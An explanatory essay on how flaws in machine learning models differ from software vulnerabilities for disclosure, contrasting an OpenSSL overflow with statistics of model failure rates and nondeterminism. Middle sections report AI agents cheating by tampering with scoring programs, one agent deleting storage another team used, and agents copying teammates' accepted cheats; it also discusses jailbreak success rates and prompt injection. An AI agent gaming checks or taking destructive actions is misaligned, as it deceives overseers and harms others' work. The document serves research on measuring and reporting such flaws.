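# How flaws in machine learning models differ from software vulnerabilities, and what this means for disclosure

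## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and what a flaw in a trained model is

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security weakness privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it once they have had time to fix it. Security researchers and software companies developed it over about thirty years for programs that people write line by line. Many products now also contain machine learning models, such as spam filters, malware detectors, image generators and chat assistants, which get their behaviour from data. When these models fail, people who notice often try to report the failure as they would a software bug. CVD suits these failures poorly in some ways, because a model may misbehave on one input in a thousand, or only on one hospital's data, and its developer may be able to make the failure rarer without eliminating it.

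The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software weaknesses since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process and each party's role. A finder discovers the weakness, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor. The vendor checks the report, prioritizes it and prepares a remedy. The parties then make the weakness public, and the deployers (whoever runs the product) install the remedy. Sometimes a coordinator such as CERT/CC helps, for instance when many vendors share the problem. The process is meant to keep attackers from gaining an advantage before the remedy is available, since a public warning without a remedy can help them more than anyone else.

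### One buffer overflow, from discovery to advisory

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many other programs include. In late 2025, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE used the company's AI analyser to find a buffer overflow in it. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. It overflows when a program copies too much data into it without checking that the data fits, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The program may then crash or, in worse cases, run an attacker's instructions.

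AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* traces the fault to one function. Some encrypted emails carry an initialization vector, a non-secret value that the recipient's software must read before it can decrypt anything. The function reserves a 16-byte buffer for the vector and then calls a helper twice, first to measure the vector in the message and then to copy that many bytes into the buffer. No code checks whether the vector fits, so a sender can overflow the buffer with a longer one. The sender doesn't need a key, because the copying happens before any cryptographic check. OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, names the file and the function. At the discovery stage, CVD assumes that a defect has a location in code like this one, and that a vendor who reads the report can look at the same lines as the finder.

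According to Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, Fort reported the bug to OpenSSL on 14 December 2025. The vendor must then confirm the report, which is easy in this case. It can build a message with an oversized vector, feed it to an unpatched copy of the library and observe the memory corruption. AISLE calls the result a reliable way to crash a program. This step assumes that anyone with the instructions and the right version can reproduce the defect.

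OpenSSL reserved an identifier for the bug in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue while the bug was still private. OpenSSL is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign these identifiers. The public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), dates the reservation to 6 January 2026, three weeks before publication. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the vulnerability, and it should list the fixed versions. Two faults should get separate identifiers if a programmer can fix one without fixing the other.

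CVE records normally indicate the type of fault by pointing to a second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that a CWE entry describes a way someone might introduce a weakness, while a CVE identifier refers to a specific product in which someone did. Fort's bug is an instance of CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write".

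The record's third assumption is that the affected versions can be listed. OpenSSL 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 had the bug, but 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 did not. Much everyday security work depends on such lists. Spring and colleagues describe scanners that check which version of a program a server runs and look up the matching CVE identifiers, without testing for the weakness itself.

Igor Ustinov wrote the fix, and OpenSSL included it in five new releases, one for each supported line of versions. This kind of repair requires an owner who can patch the software. CERT/CC considers the vendor usually best placed to correct a vulnerability at its origin. The word "fix" has a fairly strict meaning in this field. Spring and colleagues use it for removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and use "mitigation" for making the weakness harder to exploit without changing the code, for example by filtering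 inputs.

OpenSSL rated the severity of this bug "High" on its own scale. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or above as Critical. The American cybersecurity agency CISA gave the bug a score of 8.8. An attacker can exploit it over a network with little difficulty and without an account on the target, but a user has to do something, such as open the message.

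FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) says the main component of the score covers qualities "constant over time and across user environments". That is an assumption too, and it may not hold even for an ordinary overflow. WASOC's *Stack buffer overflow vulnerability in OpenSSL* (2026), a notice from the government of Western Australia, gave the same bug 9.8, the score the formula produces if no user has to do anything. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-15467* notes that the way the operating system's maintainers compile the library would reduce the overflow to a crash. Scoring also takes a lot of work. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the US National Vulnerability Database, stopped adding scores and product lists to every entry in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% in five years.

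OpenSSL published the advisory on 27 January 2026, 44 days after the report. Its *Security Policy* provides for a notice about a week ahead, giving the date and severity of the coming release but no details, so that administrators can prepare. The advisory specified which version users should install. Its last assumption is that anyone who upgrades no longer has the problem.

On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix reported that a second type of encrypted message could set off the same overflow, and Mraz published a broader description two weeks later. The advice was still to install the January releases. Getting everyone to install them takes longer. NVD's *CVE-2025-15467* lists many products that contain OpenSSL and so inherit the bug, and for some of them it marks every version as affected.

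### How a model comes by its behaviour

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as blocking messages that contain a certain phrase or allowing messages from a certain address. If the filter makes a mistake, a rule is wrong or missing, and the programmer can find the problem. Machine learning replaces these rules with statistics. The programmer writes only a general formula, $f(x;\theta)$, which turns an input $x$ (such as the words of an email) into an output (the probability that the email is spam). The parameters, $\theta$, are numbers that the programmer leaves unspecified.

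Training fills them in. It starts from random values, for which the output is worthless, and runs the formula on examples $x_i$ whose right answers $y_i$ somebody has recorded. A loss function $\ell$ measures the error on each example and is small when the output lies close to the right answer. Over $n$ examples the average loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

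The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if one nudged that parameter upwards. The training program nudges each of them the other way,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. A language model, the kind of model behind chat assistants, learns mostly like this, with a stretch of text as $x$ and the next fragment of text as $y$. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its answers. When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the surrounding program picks one, and the two go round again until the answer is complete.

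The code that runs a finished model is mostly multiplication and addition. It may contain no mistakes, and it need not include the word "spam". The parameters $\theta$ determine what the filter does with a given email. A large language model has billions of parameters, each of which affects many outputs. Suppose a user discovers that the filter blocks nearly all mail in Welsh. There is no faulty line of code for the user to report or the developer to correct. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which proposes adapting CVD to trained models, lists the remaining remedies: retraining the model, changing its architecture, or redefining its purpose.

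Nobody chose the filter's error on Welsh either. Training lowers $L(\theta)$, the average loss over the training examples, but seldom to zero, and that average doesn't cover inputs missing from the examples. If the examples contained hardly any Welsh, the filter's treatment of Welsh is a by-product of what it learned from other languages.

To turn a model into a product, the developer adds instructions, filters, sometimes other models, and access to things like a calendar or a mailbox. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a language model that can produce hate speech, in a system where a second model detects and blocks it. The developer would correctly mention the hate speech in the model card, which describes what the model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. The developer would also be correct to state in a card for the whole system that users don't see the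 hate speech.

One model can also be used in many products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a common reporting form in *FLARE-AI*, use Claude, Anthropic's model family, as an example. Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. A version number was enough for the OpenSSL advisory, but developers told Longpre's team that to repair a failure they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most of the reporting systems the team surveyed either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

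### Three kinds of report

Cattell and colleagues sort reports about machine learning systems into three kinds. Infrastructure reports concern bugs in the software that supports a model, such as the numerical libraries NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities, and all the assumptions of the OpenSSL case hold for them about as well as they do for any other software. Spring and colleagues cite a buffer overflow in TensorFlow and see no difficulty in handling it with existing practice. Fort's overflow can also serve as an example, since NVD lists a Siemens server for running AI models among the affected products.

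A model design failure occurs when someone shapes the input to change the model's output. Spammers were doing this to statistical filters by 2004, padding their messages with innocent words. The security firm Skylight Cyber later found a way to get malicious programs past a detector made by Cylance. This kind of attack can work even if the detector's code has no errors. CERT/CC published a note about Skylight's finding, but it never received a CVE identifier.

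An error report does not have to involve an adversary. Cattell and colleagues divide errors into one-off errors, which fall within the model's expected error rate, and systematic errors, which come from biases in the training data. The blocked Welsh mail would be a systematic error. They also give the example of a Google image classifier that applied harmful labels to photographs.

These kinds of flaw overlap. Cattell and colleagues also count among the systematic errors an attack in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data. It could just as well be called a design failure, because someone had to search for the prompt that did it. They say that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, can be either kind. Prompt injection may hardly matter in a simple chatbot, but it matters a good deal in an assistant that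 can read the user's email.

The sorting is still useful because it separates out infrastructure bugs, a large and fairly tractable group of reports that can go through CVD as they are. The word "flaw" mainly refers to design failures and errors, where the difficulties with rates, reproduction, repair and publication arise.

### Vulnerability, flaw and incident

Whether a design failure or an error is also a vulnerability depends on the definition, and definitions still differ after thirty years of practice. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* keeps an older wording, in which a vulnerability is a weakness in the computational logic of a component, such as code, that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Under this definition, the remedy is typically a change to the code. CERT/CC's broader definition covers any conditions or behaviours that allow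 a breach of a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause may be a design decision or a changed environment as well as a programming mistake.

The CVE Program rules in force since August 2026 join both ideas with a semicolon, so it isn't clear whether a vulnerability has to satisfy both halves. Elsewhere the rules list a violation of security policy as an example of security impact, which suggests that the second half is enough. Specialists are still working on the question. Empirical Security's *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis* came out of a group that held weekly discussions for nearly two years before concluding that it needed a working definition.

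"Flaw" is a newer technical term with two main definitions. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has set for the model. Longpre and colleagues broaden CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability to cover violations of policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system.

These definitions disagree about an image generator that draws nearly every surgeon as a man when no attacker is involved. Under Microsoft's wording this is not a vulnerability, and under CERT/CC's it is one only if fair representation counts as a security policy. For Cattell and colleagues, the behaviour is a flaw if the developer has promised to show professions in their real demographic proportions, but probably not if the developer has promised nothing. Longpre and colleagues can count it as a flaw in both cases, because their definition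 also covers implied policies. Their definition seems better for deciding which reports to accept, since the person reporting may have no documentation to consult. The narrower definition from Cattell and colleagues gives whoever has to rule on a dispute a firmer basis for the decision.

The choice of word affects where a flaw can be reported. Four of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept only vulnerabilities: those of Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and one of OpenAI's two. None of these four would accept the surgeons' report.

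From here on, *vulnerability* has CERT/CC's meaning. *Flaw* is broader and means model behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or proper use, whether or not an attacker is involved. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. OpenSSL had a vulnerability from the day it shipped the unchecked copy, but there would be no incident until somebody used it to bring down a mail server.

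## Telling an expected error from a systematic failure

One wrong answer, such as 54 for 7 × 8, is enough to show that a pocket calculator is defective, because its maker promises the right answer every time. But a spam filter that lets one piece of spam through may be working as its vendor expects, because vendors sell such models on the understanding that they make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of a missed email often leads only to a small addition to the training data, and that even thousands of missed emails may not change how the vendor works. The vendor would change how it works if someone found an easy way to get any message past the filter.

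A reporter usually has to show that the model's failure rate, the share of inputs on which it misbehaves, is higher than the vendor led people to expect. Failing that, the reporter can show that the errors fall mostly on one group of people or one kind of input, which an overall rate can hide. Suppose one message in 2,000 is in Welsh and a mail filter blocks every one of them. Those errors add at most 0.05 percentage points to the filter's overall failure rate, but the filter is useless to anyone who writes in Welsh.

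OpenSSL could confirm Fort's report with a single crash, but a single failure of a trained model rarely confirms a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) discusses two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The chatbots may have been failing at their usual rate, or they may have had a deeper problem with legal questions. To find out, somebody would have to ask them many legal questions and count the invented cases.

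### How many errors make a flaw

Cattell and colleagues describe errors ranging from those that matter only in bulk, such as missed spam, to outputs that the developer considers unacceptable even once. For errors like missed spam, it may take an enormous number of examples to show that anything is wrong. They give no general threshold and think each case needs its own judgement.

A product can have different acceptable rates for different kinds of error. Cattell and colleagues give a sample promise for a malware detector, which allows it to miss one malicious program in ten but to raise a false alarm on only one harmless file in a thousand. Most files are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would soon make the detector a nuisance. Ten false alarms in a thousand harmless files would be strong evidence that the detector breaks this promise, but missing ten malicious programs in a hundred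 would not be evidence of this, because the promise allows that rate.

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of an output that is unacceptable even once. Possessing them, real or synthetic, is a crime in many places, so a reporter there could not lawfully collect a hundred examples to estimate a rate. Attaching even one to a report may be illegal. The FLARE-AI form that Longpre and colleagues designed has a question about such material at the start, and it directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

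### Eighteen misses in a hundred

Suppose the vendor of a malware detector promises that it misses at most 10% of malicious programs. A reporter runs it on 100 of them and it misses 18. A detector that meets this standard can still miss more than 10 of 100 by chance, so the vendor will want to know how often such a detector would miss 18 or more.

If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, and the detector's success on one program has no bearing on the next, the number of misses $X$ follows a binomial distribution. The probability of 18 or more misses is

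$$P(X\ge 18)=\sum_{k=18}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 0.01.$$

Each term in the sum is the chance of exactly $k$ misses. The factor $0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k}$ is the chance of one particular pattern of $k$ misses and $100-k$ detections, and the binomial coefficient counts the patterns. A true rate below 10% would make the total smaller. A detector that keeps its promise would therefore do this badly in about one test in a hundred at most, which is a good reason for the vendor to investigate. (It doesn't follow that there is a 99% chance that the vendor broke the promise. That also depends on how often vendors break such promises.)

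A vendor can fairly ask whether the calculation's conditions are met. If the 18 missed programs are near-copies, the detector may have made one mistake that the reporter counted 18 times. The programs must also come from the population that the promise covers. Cattell and colleagues' sample promise applies to each customer's accumulated data, and only to customers with more than 100 devices. A hundred programs from a public malware archive would not test that promise, however many the detector missed.

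The result isn't evidence of a systematic failure if the reporter picked the 100 programs after seeing how the detector handled them. In a test of 1,000 programs, a detector that misses 10% will miss about 100. The reporter could then choose 100 programs that include 18 misses, none, or close to 100.

This can also happen without any dishonesty. Imagine a curious reporter who tests 5,000 programs, sorts them into 50 batches of 100 by file type, age and country of origin, and notices that one batch has 18 misses. If the promise holds in every batch, the chance that at least one of them looks this bad is

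$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.4.$$

So a detector that performs as promised would produce such a batch in two searches out of five. The reporter has two good ways to correct for this. One is to state how many batches there were and require 23 misses in the worst one, not 18, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%. The other is to treat the suspicious batch as a hint, collect 100 new programs of the same kind, and test only those. Eighteen misses among the new programs would have the original 1% probability. A complete failure, such as blocking all Welsh mail, would still be clear under either check, even if the reporter had tried fifty languages before noticing it.

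Scientists sometimes rule out this kind of picking by preregistering an experiment, which means putting its plan on record before running it. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Somebody who stumbles on a flaw could still preregister the test meant to confirm it.

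### What a clean record supports

Vendors face a related problem when they want to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a model has run $n$ times without a failure. Its true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero, since a model that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

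$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. To support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 10,000", a vendor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

Refuting the same claim takes far less work. If a model really failed once in 10,000 trials, a reporter running 5,000 fairly chosen trials would find five or more failures only about 0.02% of the time. This may help reporters, but outsiders may have to pay for every trial or run into usage limits, while a vendor can automate its tests and often has the records of millions of real uses.

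A person or program also has to check all 30,000 outputs. Checkers miss some failures, and those trials are counted as clean. When NIST searched old test records for agents that had cheated, people confirmed every case its software found. NIST still warned that the software might have missed others, and that its figures showed only what the tool had detected and were not absolute claims about any model. If a checker catches half of all failures, twice as many trials are needed. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, which may differ from the inputs the model receives at another site.

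### Biased samples on both sides

A report can look damning even if it lists only errors that are expected of the system. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system, where models and human reviewers together apply a complicated rulebook to the posts of billions of people. If such a system judged ten million posts a day and got 99.9% of them right, it would still make 10,000 mistakes a day. One critic could easily find a hundred mistakes that all went against one political party, and another could find a hundred that went against its rivals. Readers couldn't tell from either collection whether the system was biased.

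The same difficulty affects large public collections. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents that users described in public posts. An automatic classifier rates 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That percentage is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how often agents did what their users wanted in the same period, so the collection gives no failure rate. A rise in the number of posts might only mean that more people were using agents. Developers can still use the collection to learn which kinds of failure to look for.

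McGregor and colleagues describe a live trial of a way to prevent this. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The organizers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the judges only the failures. When the judges used these records to spot-check several reports, the data did not support what the reports said. But the software gave participants no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so the judges had no count of the unsafe ones. McGregor and colleagues consider labeling the most valuable feature they could add.

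A vendor can also misuse statistics by rejecting a valid report on the grounds that its examples are unrepresentative and the system is working within its normal limits. Such a claim may be true, but usually only the vendor has the data to check it. Cattell and colleagues consider it harmful to the public to accept an invalid report or reject a valid one, because people then lose trust in a system that works or keep using one that doesn't. Under their proposal, a reporter can appeal, and a vendor who has rejected a report on statistical grounds may have to show its data to independent adjudicators, in confidence if necessary.

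A vendor can easily dismiss a small sample, even when the reporter chose it fairly. Suppose the malware detector really misses 15% of programs, while its vendor promised 10%. A fair test of 100 programs would show 18 or more misses less than a quarter of the time. More often, the reporter would find fewer, perhaps 14 or 16, and the vendor could say with some justification that the result was not statistically significant. That would be a reason to test more programs rather than close the report. A vendor with millions of records could do so in an afternoon, so it seems reasonable to expect the vendor to run the additional tests once a fair sample suggests that the error rate is higher than promised.

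*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that would give the vendor some of this evidence from the start. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise what the report should contain: the system, the time, a description of the flaw with steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help prioritise it. For flaws in a model's outputs, they also ask for "statistical validity metrics", which measure how often the bad outputs appear for relevant prompts.

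A failure rate of 30% on "relevant" prompts could refer to every prompt that an ordinary user might type, or to thirty variations on the one prompt that first went wrong. To interpret the rate, the vendor needs to know how the reporter chose the prompts, how many there were and who judged the answers. Reporters don't always want to do this much work. In consultations for FLARE-AI, reporters asked for a simple form, while the people who receive reports asked for detail. The final form had six required fields and up to thirty in all.

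### Misbehaviour published as rates

Testing organisations already publish misbehaviour in this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. A model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

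That deletion would make a vivid report by itself, but its significance depends on the model. One more case of cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash would be unremarkable. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in five out of 100 runs on similar tasks, its developer should take notice, because at a rate of 0.8% this would happen in only about one in 700 tests of 100 runs. A reporter can use a published rate as a baseline, much like the vendor's promise about the malware detector, though no vendor has promised to keep to that rate.

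These rates are less exact than they look. Faisal gives a confidence interval for only one model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose result of 4.1% could plausibly be anything from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar results may well be due to chance. An average can also hide a concentrated failure, as it does with Welsh mail. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each test environment, which makes it easier to look for such failures.

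*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for the cybersecurity tests, based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. If the runs were independent, two models equally prone to cheating would differ by at least as much as the two GPT models about one time in five. If a model had cheated in none of its 475 runs, one could conclude only that its true rate was probably below 0.6%.

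How often agents cheat also depends as much on the situation as on the model. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a reporter found cheating in a third of runs and a vendor found it in 2%, both could be right, and they would need to compare their instructions and set-ups before disputing the rates.

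### When an attacker chooses the input

Security researchers may object that this counting doesn't apply to them, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Ordinary encrypted email may never contain the oversized vector that crashes OpenSSL, so the library's failure rate on ordinary email could be zero, but the vulnerability was still serious. On this view, a researcher who deliberately makes a model fail has shown what an attacker could do, and the failure rate is irrelevant.

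The objection is right about average error rates on ordinary inputs, but those rates don't measure how well a model withstands attack. Skylight's method of bypassing the Cylance malware detector is a good example. If an attacker can use it to disguise almost any malicious program, customers can't judge their safety from the share of undisguised programs that the detector misses. A vendor who replied to such a report that its miss rate was still under 10% would not have addressed the reported flaw.

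A single successful attack on a trained model often shows less than a single software crash. Fort's report identified a missing check, and anyone who reads the code can see that every oversized vector will get through. A prompt that once got a harmful answer from a chatbot has no such explanation. It may work only for that request, or it may have worked by luck on the hundredth try, since repeated runs of one prompt can give different answers. To know what an attacker has gained, the vendor needs to know how often the method succeeds across the tasks attackers want to use it for.

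*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack's success rate is meaningful only if testers define the population of harmful requests, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. Otherwise, a method with a 65% success rate need not be better than one with 40%. The paper compares this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one.

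The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed with a probability of 1.4% on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some are much better at this than others. In the company's public attack competition of November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but about three quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded, while the others averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate therefore reflects the participants' skill as well as the models' robustness, and it would badly underestimate an expert's success rate.

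The competition also shows why proof that a model can fail is often of limited use. Even the most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant failed in 11.4%. Any vendor's model can very probably be broken, so the vendor learns little from one successful attack. One demonstration is enough if a single bad output is unacceptable, or if one success gives the attacker everything, as when an assistant forwards the contents of a mailbox. For most other attacks, the vendor needs to know how widely the method works and how much effort it takes.

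The judges at DEF CON reached a similar position over two days. They sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the reports demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. Some participants found this frustrating, so the judges introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then began to mass-produce single jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer, whose early reports were all single jailbreaks, was annoyed first by the rejections and then by the end of the $50 bounty. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show that his attacks worked more generally, and he left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small payments.

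## Reproducing a failure that occurs only some of the time

Vendors usually start on a report by trying to reproduce the failure. An oversized vector overflows the buffer in every unpatched copy of OpenSSL, so a vendor who follows the instructions and sees no overflow has good reason to doubt the report. With a chatbot, a vendor can enter the reporter's exact prompt and get a harmless answer even though the reporter's transcript is genuine. A failure rate can be measured across many different inputs or across many runs of the same input.

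### Chance in the choice of words

The program around a language model normally picks each fragment of text, or token, by a random draw from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the program replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, the probabilities stay as they are. At $T=0.5$, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes one of 94% and 6%. The formula is undefined at $T=0$, so the program takes the most likely token instead. Many programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Because each token's probabilities depend on the tokens already generated, one unusual draw near the start can change everything after it.

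This variation affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another model then labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5% over five runs at temperature 0 and 24% over five runs at temperature 1. A changed label isn't always a safety failure, since a refusal may only have turned into a partial answer with warnings. Someone who sent each request only once could not have told which ones were unstable.

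### Different answers with the randomness turned off

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which one would expect to prevent this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), one of several works to measure the variation, reports that GPT-4o mini's output varied about a quarter of the time at that setting.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to rounding and server load. Computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

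A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. If the server received the same batch again, it would produce exactly the same answers. But users can't control or see who else is using the service, so the variation looks random to them.

Rounding differences usually change a token's probability too little to matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found almost no effect on probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the answers may differ from that point on.

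To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then changed the server's arithmetic so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

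Rounding can change a model's answer as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls the random draw but doesn't affect the probabilities (*CoRun*, 2026).

Vendors could remove this source of variation, and doing so slows the model less than it used to. In a small test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the company's better version of the method. Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a system that removes the variation only for requests that need it. A service that had already removed the variation and logged every seed and setting could reproduce a reported answer exactly, as long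 as it kept the same model and software. Switching the method on after a report arrived would be less useful. The vendor would then get the same answer every time, but it might not be the one the reporter saw.

### Inputs and updates that users can't see

Two people who type the same words may give the model different inputs. Most assistants add a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that users don't normally see. Some also add notes from a user's earlier conversations, or search results that change from day to day. Some services choose between several models for each request, so the same question may go to different models.

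*Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a blogger's account, describes a month of user complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was getting worse. The company attributed the decline to three changes in the product around the model, including one line of a system prompt that lowered scores on an evaluation by 3%. It ruled out the programming interface (API), through which other companies use the model, as a source of the decline. A researcher who tried to confirm the complaints through the API could have run any number of tests without encountering the cause.

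The model may also have changed since the reporter used it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a vendor can alter a hosted model, including further training, a new system prompt, and quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Vendors often don't tell users about these changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a vendor's compliance documents may therefore differ from the one customers are using.

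### What "could not reproduce" is worth

Suppose a prompt makes a model fail with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. As with a clean test record, all $k$ runs go well with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. If the rate is 5% and the vendor tries the prompt 20 times, the vendor has a 36% chance of never seeing the failure. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate $p$, the vendor must try the prompt $k$ times, where $k$ is the smallest whole number for which $(1-p)^k \le 0.05$. At a rate of 5%, that is 59 tries.

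| Failure rate per run | Chance that 20 tries show nothing | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A vendor's reply that it "could not reproduce" a failure is weak evidence against the report unless it states the number of tries, because the strength of the evidence depends on that number. Suppose a vendor thinks a report of a failure in 5% of tries is as likely to be true as false, and expects no failures if it is false. After five tries without a failure, the vendor should still give the report a 44% chance of being true. That chance falls to 26% after 20 such tries and to about 5% after 59.

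The reporter may also have misjudged the rate. Someone who sees a failure on the first try may think it happens all the time, but thousands of people may have sent similar prompts, with only those who saw the failure reporting it. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that a handful of tries will be enough to reproduce it.

Even 59 tries may provide much less evidence than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of failing. On an otherwise idle test server at temperature 0, the vendor may get the same answer 59 times, which is no more informative than getting it once. Or a service may keep each user on one server throughout a session. If one server in twenty always fails and the others never do, the failure rate over all users is 5%, but a vendor who makes all 59 tries in one session has a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

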